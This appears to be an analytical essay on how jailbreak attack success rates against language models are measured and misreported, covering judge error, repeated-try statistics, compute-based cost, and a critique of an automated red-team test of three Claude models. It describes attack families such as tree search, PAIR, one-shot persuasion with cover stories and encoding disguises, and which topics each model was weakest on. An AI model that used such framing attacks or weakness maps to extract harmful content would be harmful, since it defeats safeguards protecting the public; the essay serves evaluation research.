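Human labels are the reference for all these comparisons, but they contain errors too. Timm and colleagues had five members of their red team label 600 answers, mostly from 2026 models, and a second person label a fifth of them. Agreement was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The automated judge's label differed from the human label on 84 answers. People relabeled those answers without seeing either label, which reversed 18 of the original human labels.

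Five of those reversals concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The first labellers had marked five of its 100 sampled answers as jailbroken, but none were after the second reading, so human error alone had raised the rate from 0% to 5%. Timm and colleagues rechecked only the disagreements, so any mistake that both people and the automated judge had made would have gone uncorrected. The labellers were experts in red teaming rather than in chemistry or biology, so they could judge whether an answer was specific, but not always whether it was correct.

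A panel of judges, such as the five used in one test of Claude models, can outvote a mistake that one judge makes alone, but not a mistake that most of them share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where a panel of four was nearly unanimous and still wrong.

For their main result, Schwinn and colleagues took 6,642 answers from four open models, all flagged as harmful by a small trained version of StrongREJECT, and had people check them. The labellers judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful, even though they counted partial compliance and instructions that wouldn't work as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) In 2024 the same judge had shown almost no bias.

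Four other judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. One judge had already flagged every answer in the subset as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right and left the difficult cases, so the four judges wouldn't necessarily be wrong half the time on a normal test.

### Why low rates suffer most

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, its effect on the rate follows from a short formula:

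$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity}).$$

The first term counts harmful answers that the judge catches, and the second counts harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Suppose a model's true rate is 2% and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%:

$$0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.03 = 0.018 + 0.0294 = 0.0474.$$

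Suppose 20 out of 1,000 answers are harmful. The judge catches 18 of them but also flags about 29 of the 980 harmless ones, so most of its flags are wrong. The tester would report a rate of 4.74%, more than double the true rate of 2%.

The same judge has very different effects at other rates:

| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00% |
| 1% | 3.87% |
| 2% | 4.74% |
| 10% | 11.70% |
| 40% | 37.80% |

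This judge overestimates the rate of harmful answers when the true rate is below about 23% and underestimates it when the true rate is higher. Safe and unsafe models therefore look more alike than they are. If a developer halved the true rate from 2% to 1%, the observed rate would fall by less than a fifth.

When nearly all answers are harmless, a judge's specificity affects the observed rate far more than its sensitivity. In the 2% example, lowering sensitivity by ten points changes the observed rate from 4.74% to 4.54%, while lowering specificity by two points raises it to 6.70%. Timm and colleagues' judge had a specificity of 97.7% and a sensitivity of 76.4%, which is the right trade-off at low rates. It still flagged two of the 100 GPT-5.5 answers, and both were false alarms.

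False positives inflate the measured success rate more when a tester tries each request repeatedly and counts it as broken after a single flag. If a model refuses every time and the judge has an independent 3% chance of wrongly flagging each refusal, the chance of at least one false success is 26% after ten attempts and 95% after 100. Schwinn and colleagues saw a similar effect with an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before they corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They advise testers to collect several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

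### Working back to the true rate

The formula can be turned round. The result is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.0474 + 0.97 - 1}{0.90 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.0174}{0.87} = 0.02.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for any test that uses a model judge. The correction works well only if the denominator is large. For the moderation tool in Wan and colleagues' test, the denominator is about 0.23, so dividing by it makes any error in the numerator more than four times as large.

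The correction also needs error rates for the answers under test, because rates measured on other answers may not apply. Gao measured the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity at 97.4% on 596 answers from the classifier's own validation set, compared with 56.3% in Wan and colleagues' data. In MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, the judge had a false-alarm rate of 37.9% on the calibration set but flagged only 11.08% of answers to plain requests. Using that false-alarm rate in the correction would give a true rate of harmful answers below zero. The calibration answers were probably much harder to judge than the answers to plain requests.

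A judge's error rates can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is right on 80% of the answers from each. The judge reports 46% for one and 60% for the other because its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. They also cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe style of answer peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting two models with one shared set of error rates can itself introduce bias. A fair comparison therefore needs separate human labels for each model.

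### What a human-audited sample would fix

Human labels on a random sample of the test's own answers would supply the missing error rates, but the sample has to be large. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate θ as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}.$$

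Here p is the observed rate on n answers, q<sub>0</sub> is specificity, q<sub>1</sub> is sensitivity, and m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people have labelled. In the 2% example, with 1,000 test answers and labels on 200 harmless and 100 harmful ones, the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 5.1%. Labelling 2,000 harmless answers instead of 200 narrows it to 0.3% to 3.7%. Labelling more harmful answers barely narrows it, because their term in the formula is multiplied by θ², which is only 0.0004.

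When flags are rare, it takes less work to have people read all of them. In the example, they would read 47 answers and confirm 18, so the rate is at least 1.8%. Gao and Schwinn and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct). This also gives 1.8%, but only if the precision is measured on the test itself. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the same judge would have a precision of 97%, and using that figure would give a "corrected" rate of 4.6%.

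Reading only the flagged answers won't reveal the harmful ones that the judge missed. The example has two of these among its 953 unflagged answers, and a random sample of 200 unflagged answers has a 62% chance of including neither. If people read 200 and found none harmful, up to 1.8% of the unflagged answers could still be harmful. The tester could then report that between 1.8% and about 3.5% of all 1,000 answers were harmful, although people had read fewer than 250.

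## How does the attacker's effort change the rate?

An attacker who gets a refusal can ask again and may get a different answer, so the share of requests that get a harmful answer at least once rises with the number of tries. How fast it rises depends on whether the model is slightly vulnerable on every request or very vulnerable on a few.

### Many tries at one request

Suppose each try at a certain request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

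$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ tries}) = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to the study that allowed 392 answers per request for its own attack and one for the rival attack. If a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of tries (p = 1%), the probability of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup> ≈ 0.98.

That result holds for a single request. Testers often have only an average over many requests, and the formula can go badly wrong with an average. Suppose that one request in ten has p = 10% and the other nine have p = 0. The average is still 1%, but 392 tries break only the vulnerable tenth:

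| Tries per request | Requests broken if all have p = 1% | Requests broken if one in ten has p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 10.0% |

A test with one try per request can't distinguish these two models. For a given average p, the rate after repeated tries is highest when every request has the same p, because the formula's curve flattens as p grows. Putting an average into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the rate rather than an estimate.

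Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of the spread in two Llama 2 chat models. They sent 100 harmful requests to the models, 49 times under each of 49 sampling settings, which included different temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries climbed as the temperature rose. More requests had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one, which hardly changes the average but makes at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

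Repetition alone can account for much of the success that testers attribute to a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model and used a model to judge the answers. By this measure, no request drew a harmful answer when asked once, but 25 (50%) had done so after 100 repeats of the same wording. One author's informal reading of the answers gave a rate of about 42%. Checking for refusal phrases gave 100%, partly because this method counted incoherent text as a success.

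Chouldechova and colleagues got an 83% success rate on a similar model by repeating 160 plain requests 50 times at a very high temperature. An earlier study reported 88% for its best jailbreak on that model with about the same number of tries. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different judges and many of the 160 requests weren't really harmful. Still, anyone who reports a jailbreak's success over 50 tries should also report the result of making 50 plain requests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a current product would probably refuse more consistently and might suspend the account long before the fiftieth try.

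### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

Most real tests fall between the two columns of the table. Each request follows the formula with its own p, so some requests succeed within a few attempts while others take many. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that if enough requests have a p close to zero, the average across requests follows a power law, which changes much more slowly than the exponential curve for any single request.

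Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this to predict the result of a large test from a small one. They assume that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If ASR<sub>n</sub> is the share of requests broken within n tries, the prediction for a larger number N is

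$$\mathrm{ASR}_N \approx 1 - (1 - \mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent α comes from fitting the distribution to the small test, and it is lower when more requests have a p near zero. For example, when α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in tries halves the share of requests that are still unbroken, so if 40% of requests break within 100 tries, the formula predicts that 70% will break within 1,000.

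Feng and colleagues checked the method on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the repeated-try formula, was off by 12.0 points. It assumes that a request will never succeed if all 100 tries failed, so it tends to predict too low a rate.

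The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made random changes to the text did worse than a trained attacker on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker.

Other researchers doubt that one smooth curve fits every case. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, finds that the exponent drifts as the number of tries grows, and uses a different distribution to extrapolate from 100 tries to 10,000 on small open models. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that some requests got harmful answers on nearly every try, while many got none in 100 tries, so it adds to its model a separate group of requests with no chance of success (p = 0).

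If some requests have a zero chance (p) of drawing a harmful answer on any try, the share of requests that have drawn one levels off below 100%, however long the attacker continues. But 100 failures in a row on a request can't establish that its p is zero, because they are also compatible with a p of 3%. A forecast far beyond the tested number of tries therefore depends heavily on assumptions about the requests that never drew a harmful answer in testing.

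The formula also assumes that tries are independent, which they often aren't. In Biroli's model, all answers to one rewording of a request have the same chance of success. Suppose one rewording in ten has a 50% chance and the rest have none. Ten answers to a single rewording then succeed about 10% of the time, while one answer to each of ten random rewordings succeeds about 40% of the time. Both would appear in a report as ten tries. An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, so p can also change from one try to the next. Some testers, including those who ran a large test of three Claude models, therefore report success by refinement step.

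### What zero successes can show

A tester who sees no harmful answers in n independent tries has not shown that p is zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run of n failures would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If none of 100 tries succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3%. The 3.6% given earlier for 100 requests comes from a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% in each tail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, for no successes in 520 requests, the number in AdvBench.

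The same paper calculates how often a model that sometimes gives harmful answers would pass a test by chance. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test with 313 requests, the size of StrongREJECT, finds no harmful answers 73% of the time. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 requests, and the largest of the eight test sets in the paper has 2,100. If the true rate is 1%, 299 requests are enough to reach the same 5%. Public test sets can therefore usually catch a model that fails once in a hundred requests but not one that fails once in a thousand, which could matter a lot for a service that handles millions of requests.

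Repeating a small set of requests to get a large n raises the same problem as using near-duplicate wordings. Suppose a tester sends 50 requests 20 times each and sees no harmful answers. Dividing 3 by 1,000 gives an upper bound of 0.3%, but if 5.8% of all harmful requests got a harmful answer on every try, a random sample of 50 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them.

How much the repeats are worth depends on how similar the answers to one request are. Statisticians express this as a design effect,

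$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where m is the number of answers per request and ρ is their correlation. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers they are worth. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 answers to 350 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.171. Its design effect was 5.15, so the answers were worth only about 1,716 independent ones. With the same correlation, the 1,000 answers in the example would be worth about 235, for a bound of roughly 1.3%.

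*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for this kind of clustering. These don't help when every attack fails, because identical results give no information about the correlation, ρ. The tester then has to use an estimate of ρ from another test or, more safely, use the number of requests as the sample size.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects when a trial records none. The same question applies to adversarial testing, because if 1,000 weak jailbreaks produce no harmful answers, we can put a tight upper bound on the success rate of weak jailbreaks but not of stronger ones.

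### Attempts, queries, compute, hours and dollars

Testers report effort in several units, and each leaves something out:

| Unit | What the tester counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Tries at a request | Whether a try is one message or a long conversation |
| Queries | Calls to the target model | Work on other models, and the cost of each call |
| Compute | Arithmetic done by the models | Human work, and the price the attacker actually pays |
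| Expert hours | Time spent by skilled people | Skill, tools and knowledge from earlier attacks |
| Dollars | Usually the price of model calls | Labour, and the cost of building the tools |

Even "query" has no fixed meaning. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for attack research, counts every pass through the model, while other testers count only the answers that a judge sees. Nguyen and colleagues ran one attack that used 250 rounds of optimisation, with a batch of 512 candidates, to produce one final answer per request. The toolbox would count many thousands of queries where the other testers would count one. It records queries, elapsed time and compute separately, because a merged figure would hide which attacks are efficient for which attacker.

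Hours and dollars are closer to what an attacker cares about, but they depend more on who is attacking. The UK's AI Security Institute reports the hours its experts spend, and a newcomer might need far longer. Timm and colleagues estimate the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, but only for an attacker who already has their toolkit. That cost rises more than fivefold if the attacker skips a cheap screening step.

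### Putting attacks on one compute scale

A model that complies on the first try and one that refuses until the tenth both have a rate of 100% after ten tries. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims to make different attacks comparable by measuring them all in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

They estimate the cost of running a model as

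$$C \approx 2NL,$$

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and L is the length of the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with 7 billion parameters that writes 250 tokens uses about 3.5 trillion operations, or 3.5 teraFLOPs. Computing gradients, which show how a change in the input would affect the output, costs about twice as much per pass. The total for each try includes the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge.

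Ehghaghi and colleagues then plot the share of requests broken against the average compute spent per request. One summary of this curve is the compute at which the attacker has broken half the requests. Another, average efficiency, is meant to measure how much success the attacker gains per unit of compute.

They tested ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, allowing up to ten tries per request and running everything with ten random seeds. One attack fills in ready-made templates. Another is PAIR, the automated attacker that revises its own jailbreaks. The third is a gradient search, which needs access to the target's internals and tests 128 candidate changes at every step. These are some of the HarmBench results:

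| Model | Gradient search: broken in 10 tries | TeraFLOPs to break half | Templates: broken in 10 tries | TeraFLOPs to break half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base model | 100% | 59 | 100% | 9 |
| after training on example answers | 31% | not reached | 50% | 52 |
| after preference training | 52% | 521 | 67% | 41 |
| after final reinforcement learning | 54% | 504 | 90% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 20 | 99% | 8 |
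| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 400 | 94% | 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | not reached | 86% | 21 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 67% | 189 | 83% | 25 |

The Tulu base model shows the advantage of measuring compute. Both attacks broke every request within ten tries, but the gradient search needed over six times as much compute as the other attack to break half of them. For the later Tulu stages, the ordinary success rate already shows most of the differences. Training on example answers made the model hardest to break, and it lost part of that resistance in later stages, which also optimised for other goals.

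Extra safety training cut PAIR's success against Qwen3 from 98% to 75% and barely affected templates, but it made the model easier to break by gradient search. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used attacks in ordinary language and so didn't cover the strange strings that gradient search finds. In the safety-trained model, the compute templates needed to succeed on half the requests differed about fivefold between harassment and cybercrime.

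The compute figures for gradient search overstate how much model size increases resistance. Succeeding on half the requests took 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so by the formula each pass through it takes about 15 times as much compute, however well it resists. The success rates, 73% on the largest model and 99% on the smallest, are better evidence that the largest model resisted more. For templates, compute rose only 2.8-fold, partly because the judge stays the same size and accounts for nearly all the compute when the target is tiny.

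The absolute figures also need caution. At the text lengths the paper gives, one judgment would take around 30 teraFLOPs, yet some published totals are below 10. For the gradient search, "not reached" means not reached within ten steps, a very short search compared with the 250 steps Nguyen and colleagues used. The method is also hard to apply to closed products such as Claude or ChatGPT, because their developers don't publish parameter counts. An attacker on such a product pays the listed price per token rather than the developer's computing costs.

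### A success rate or a cost as the headline

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for measuring the cost of an attack, by analogy with computer security. Engineers in that field rate a lock or a cipher by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. Few systems are unbreakable, so a defender mostly wants to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Cost also still distinguishes between models when attack success rates have reached 100% on all of them, and it doesn't depend on an arbitrary limit of ten or 100 tries.

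The main weakness of measuring the attacker's cost to a first success is that it can't be calculated until an attack succeeds. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) proposes the number of answers until the first unsafe one as a safety measure, and notes that the chance per answer may be as low as one in a million. At that rate, a tester with ten tries per request would almost never see a success, and could report only that the cost exceeds the amount spent. In the example where nine requests in ten never succeed (p = 0), the average cost per request is infinite, although an attacker can break the remaining tenth in about ten tries each.

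A rate at a fixed budget avoids this. It can be calculated for every model, including one that never fails, and it has a simple upper bound. But a single budget can mislead, as the reversal on GPT-4.1-mini shows. The rate also depends on the rule for counting success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers counting a request as broken only if every try succeeds, which suits an attacker who needs a reliable method. Under this rule, more tries lower the rate. A jailbreak that works 90% of the time succeeds ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

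Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of success against number of tries, which includes both kinds of headline figure. If only one fits, the fixed-budget rate seems better for comparing frontier products on a list of requests, because attacks on the strongest products may never succeed, which leaves no effort per success to calculate. The rate should be reported for at least two budgets. A model whose rate rises from 5% at one try to 6% at 100 tries has a few weak spots that its developer could look for, while one that goes from 1% to 50% is weak almost everywhere.

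The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak is the more natural measure, because an attacker needs to find it only once. But this measure describes only the first attacker's effort. Once somebody publishes the jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

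## What did a large automated test of three Claude models find?

On 15 June 2026, Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) published an automated test of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 (AI4I, *Jailbreaks and frontier models*, 2026). Franco later revised the study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), to add Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, and to replace the judges. In the revised results, the attacks that Franco ran in full on all three models succeeded in 2.72% of attempts against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1.

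The newest model therefore failed three times as often as the one it replaced. It was not necessarily three times as easy to break, because Franco used a different attacker against it and the models often returned nothing. Franco reports enough counts to check much of this.

### Requests, attacks and judges

Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from cybersecurity and child safety to copyright and medical advice. The list is many times longer than most in this field, so sampling error is small. Even counting only the requests and not the repeated attempts on them, the margin of error on a rate of 8.19% is about 0.6 percentage points.

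It is less certain what the list represents. Franco ran the test with HackAgent, a toolkit from the same laboratory. According to its documentation, *Selecting intent categories*, the categories are based on a public project called OmniSafeBench-MM. If the requests also come from that project, developers could have trained on them. The list also includes requests for medical advice, legal advice and imitation of a person's style, which a developer might reasonably want the model to answer.

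The test used four families of attack, and an open-weight model without refusals acted as the attacker in each. In tree search, which Franco calls TAP, the attacker writes several versions of a request, keeps the most promising and revises them based on the target's replies, for up to three rounds. PAIR also revises its prompts, in this test for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams. One-shot persuasion (PAP) rewrites the request once, adding an argument or a cover story, and does not use the target's reply. The fourth family, h4rm3l, applies six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates.

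A fast scorer rated the answers during each attack, and only those it flagged went to a panel of judges. The first panel had three models, and two had to agree. One of the three confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged answers, so in practice an answer needed only one vote from the other two. The revised panel has five judges, and four must agree. Their confirmation rates still differ widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the flagged answers, and GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%.

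Changing the judges alone changed the results. Tree search's rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 11.51% to 8.52%, and its rate against Fable 5 fell from 6.10% to 5.02%. But the number of confirmed PAIR successes against Fable 5 rose from 162 to 177, so the new panel sometimes accepts answers that the old one rejected.

### Disguises failed and cover stories worked

These are the revised counts, with the rate by attempts in brackets:

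| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| One-shot persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| Those two combined | 902 of 15,652 (5.76%) | 426 of 15,652 (2.72%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.19%) |
| PAIR, incomplete | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | not run |
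| Fixed disguises | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |

The PAIR campaigns covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, where a software fault stopped the run. In the first three rows, the requests and attack families are the same for all three models.

Franco concludes that adaptive attacks do far better than static ones. The raw percentages exaggerate the difference because an "attempt" means different things in different rows. In tree search, an attempt is a whole search on one request, which can involve sending the target up to a few dozen prompts. With the fixed disguises, an attempt is a single prompt, and every request got six of them. Even if each of the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 came from a different request, the disguises worked on 1.0% of requests. Counted by request, tree search did at least eight times as well, which is still a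 large difference but much smaller than the fiftyfold gap in the raw percentages.

"Adaptive" is also the wrong word for much of what worked. One-shot persuasion uses a single prompt per request and never responds to the model's replies, yet it produced 597 of the 1,282 successes against Fable 5.1. Elsewhere in the study, Franco gives a better description, that successful attacks change the apparent purpose of a request while unsuccessful ones only change how its text looks. That fits the figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Nobody ran the text disguises against Fable 5.1, so we don't know whether it resists them equally well.

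More than half of the successful searches against each Fable model succeeded in the first round. Franco infers that extra rounds help an attacker little and that the models' deeper refusals are stable. But the searches stopped after three rounds, which is too few to show this, because success rates can keep rising for hundreds of tries, as they did for Feng and colleagues.

### Each model had different weak spots

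The averages hide large differences by topic. These are some of the success rates by category, in percent:

| Category | Tree search: Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Persuasion: Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 11.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Child safety | 18.6 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Criminal and economic | 11.5 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 15.7 |
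| Ethical and social | 8.0 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 11.3 |
| Privacy | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests. Across both attacks, it gave harmful answers in 26.7% of attempts on phishing and ransomware and 21.9% on exploit development, while the two Fable models stayed at or near zero. Fable 5.1 did badly on topics where a professional or literary purpose sounds plausible, giving harmful answers in 45.6% of attempts on psychological manipulation and 31.7% on white-collar crime. Fable 5 did badly in few areas, but it had the highest rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

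An operator choosing between these models would learn more from the category results than from the ranking. But the highest rates are the worst of 165 combinations of model and subcategory, and some subcategories have as few as 28 requests, so some of these rates would probably be lower in a fresh sample. The 45.6% rate is also unusually sensitive to the judges' rule, because harmful instructions on that topic contain much of the same material as advice on protecting oneself.

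The Fable models' low rates of harmful answers on cybersecurity may be due as much to filters as to training. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Refusals and fallback* lists both models, but not Opus 4.8, among those with classifiers that can decline cyberattack requests.

### How many judges have to agree

Franco kept each judge's verdicts, so it is possible to see how the combined rates change with the number of votes required:

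| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 does worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, but the gap is less than half a point in both cases and could be chance, so I would call those rows a tie. Fable 5.1 does worse if the rule requires three or more votes, and clearly so under the two strictest rules.

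Moving from four votes to five cuts the rate by a factor of 4.2 for Opus 4.8, 3.3 for Fable 5 and only 2.0 for Fable 5.1, which contradicts Franco's claim that the reduction is similar for every model. The ratio between the two Fable models' rates grows from 2.2 at one vote to 5.0 at five. Franco takes this as a sign of truly harmful answers rather than noise in the judging. It is some evidence for that, but the same pattern would appear if the judges shared a bias against one model's style of answer, as happened with Claude 2.1 in the study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite.

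People would have to read a large sample to separate the two explanations, and Franco arranged such an audit only for the fixed disguises. For persuasion against Fable 5.1, Franco read a small random sample of answers that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied the requested content. Franco counts these as jailbreaks, consistent with the labelling rules of Timm and colleagues. However, Schwinn and colleagues found cases where a panel of four judges was nearly unanimous and wrong, and a small sample is weak evidence for more than 3,000 confirmed answers.

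The panel also didn't review any answers that the scorer had passed as harmless, so any harmful answers the scorer missed went uncounted. Franco therefore calls the published rates lower bounds, which is true only if the panel judged few harmless answers to be harmful. If it made no such errors and the scorer caught 80% of the harmful answers, Fable 5.1's true rate would be about 10.2% rather than 8.19%.

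### Attempts that got no answer

An empty response can't be harmful, so a model that often returns nothing will have a low attack success rate. In the combined results, Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% and Fable 5 only 56.1%. Franco therefore recalculated the rates over answered attempts alone. The two kinds of rate are related by

$$\text{rate over all attempts} = \text{share answered} \times \text{rate among answered attempts}.$$

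For tree search against Fable 5, this gives 0.516 × 9.74% ≈ 5.02%. Dividing one published rate by the other gives the share answered in each case:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Share answered | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
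| Persuasion, answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Share answered | 98% | 61% | 80% |

Under tree search, the three models' rates are similar, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 almost disappears, so that advantage came mainly from returning nothing. Under persuasion, the rates remain far apart, at 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1, which is nearly 14 times Fable 5's rate. Franco concludes that the models differ in their resistance to framing but hardly differ in their resistance to search.

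The calculation doesn't support a claim that strong. Franco describes the persuasion rates as covering prompts that all the models answered, but each rate covers the prompts that one model answered, and those sets differ. Fable 5 may have returned nothing to the most blatant prompts and answered the milder ones. A fairer comparison would include only the prompts that all three models answered.

The recalculated rate also depends on how a model refuses. Suppose two equally safe models each receive 100 prompts, refuse 60 and give five harmful answers. If the first returns an empty response whenever it refuses, its rate among answered attempts is 5 out of 40, or 12.5%. If the second writes out its refusals, they count as answers, and its rate is 5 out of 100, or 5%.

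Claude models probably differ in this way. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, from June, explains that the response came back empty when a classifier declined a request before Fable 5 had produced any output. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* similarly reports that testers using the programming interface got no answer to a flagged prompt unless they had set up a second model to take over. A safeguard, rather than the model's own training, therefore probably caused some of Fable 5's empty responses.

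Franco warns that the test did not model production safeguards such as system prompts, output filters and monitoring, but at least some classifiers were probably running on the Fable models anyway. These classifiers can't easily account for every empty response. Cybersecurity requests make up about 9% of the list, yet Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of the combined attempts. Besides cybersecurity, Anthropic's June documentation listed only three blocked categories (biology, help with building rival models, and extracting the model's reasoning), although it allowed for blocks outside them. Faults in the gateway that connected Franco's software to the models could account for some of the remaining empty responses.

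The rate over all attempts better measures how often the tested service failed, because an attacker gains nothing from an empty response, whatever caused it. The rate among answered attempts is useful for investigating why the service failed and for guessing what might happen if a developer loosened its filters.

### Was Fable 5.1 really easier to break?

Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a version of Qwen3-32B, but attacked Fable 5.1 with a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. A better attacker would raise Fable 5.1's rate even if the two Fable models were equally robust. In the tree search against Fable 5.1, the attacker model also replaced the usual scorer, so the panel may have received a different selection of answers. Franco has not rerun the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer attacker. Franco defends the direction of the change between the two Fable models, but not its exact size.

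Part of that defence is the claim that a stronger attacker should help every method about equally. Franco puts the gap between the Fable models at 16-fold for persuasion and "exactly zero" for tree search among answered attempts. The tables give 18-fold for persuasion and a rise from 9.74% to 12.07% for tree search. I also doubt the premise. Unlike one-shot persuasion, tree search can recover from a badly written prompt by trying again, so a more skilful writer could easily help persuasion more.

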